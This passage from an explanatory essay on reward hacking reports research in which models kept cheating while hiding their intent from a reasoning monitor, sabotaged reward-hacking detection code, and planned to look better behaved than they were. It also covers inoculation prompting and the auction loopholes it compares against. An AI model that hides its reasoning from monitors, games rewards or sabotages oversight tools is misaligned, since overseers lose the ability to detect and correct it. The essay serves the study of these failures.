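Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so that the model lost points when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. This helped at first, but with enough training the model kept cheating and stopped revealing the intention in its reasoning, and the monitor missed most of the cases. The penalty applied to visible intent, which is a proxy for cheating, so the model could avoid the penalty and still cheat.

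This result gives developers a reason to keep at least one monitor out of the reward. A monitor that only informs people can still help them find and repair a faulty task, so that the exploit no longer earns reward. Even then, the monitor can influence training indirectly. If developers keep changing the reward until the monitor flags nothing, they select for models that it cannot catch, though this pressure is much weaker than using the monitor to score every attempt. Baker and colleagues recommend not putting direct pressure on the reasoning, even if the model then behaves somewhat less well.

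Current models that recognise tests create a similar difficulty. If Fable 5.2 cheats less because the prompt mentions a benchmark, a developer who selects for low cheating rates may get a model that is better at noticing tests, even if nobody trained against the test directly.

### Telling the learner that the exploit is allowed

In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence that a loophole in training can affect how a model behaves elsewhere, whereas the harm from a loophole in a payment rule is financial and usually ends when the loophole is closed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues started with a model that had not yet had safety training. They told it about several exploits, either in additional training documents or in its prompt, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could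 be exploited.

The model learned to use the exploits. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, none of which the reward had encouraged. When Anthropic's researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was.

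Ordinary safety training only partly corrected this. The training used chat-like conversations, so the model learned to behave well in conversation but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the problem was gone.

The researchers then tried what they call inoculation prompting, changing a line in the model's training instructions so that exploiting the tasks counted as acceptable. The model still hacked its reward in more than 99 percent of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. They attribute the drop to an association in human-written text between cheating and other bad conduct. Under this explanation, a model that cheats against its instructions learns to act like someone who does such things, while a model that has permission to cheat does not make the connection.

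Later work supports parts of this account. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which, again, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Wichers and colleagues found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that asking for an unwanted behaviour during training can make a model less likely to show it later, when the request is absent. They trained on fixed examples instead of a reward, so their experiments are better evidence for inoculation in general than for its use against a learner that searches for exploits.

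The size of the effect in ordinary training is uncertain. To study the consequences of hacking, Anthropic's researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and told the model about the exploits beforehand, which made hacking far more common than a developer would normally allow. The experiment did not measure how much misbehaviour would follow from an occasional exploit that a model discovered by itself.

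Auctions have no close counterpart to inoculation. If California's grid operator had told JP Morgan that its bids were acceptable, the bank would have collected the same payments with less fear of a fine. Hogan's proposal to let firms use a flaw after reporting it also grants permission, but it is meant to reveal the flaw, and it assumes that permission doesn't change the firm's desire for profit. If the explanation is right, inoculation works because the learner's motives are still forming and depend partly on how it interprets its own behaviour.

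Permitting exploits also does not fix the reward. In Anthropic's experiment, a model that passes by exploiting the tests has not learned to write the programs that the tasks required. A developer would still have to find and repair the exploitable tasks, and could use inoculation to limit the harm from exploits that remain.
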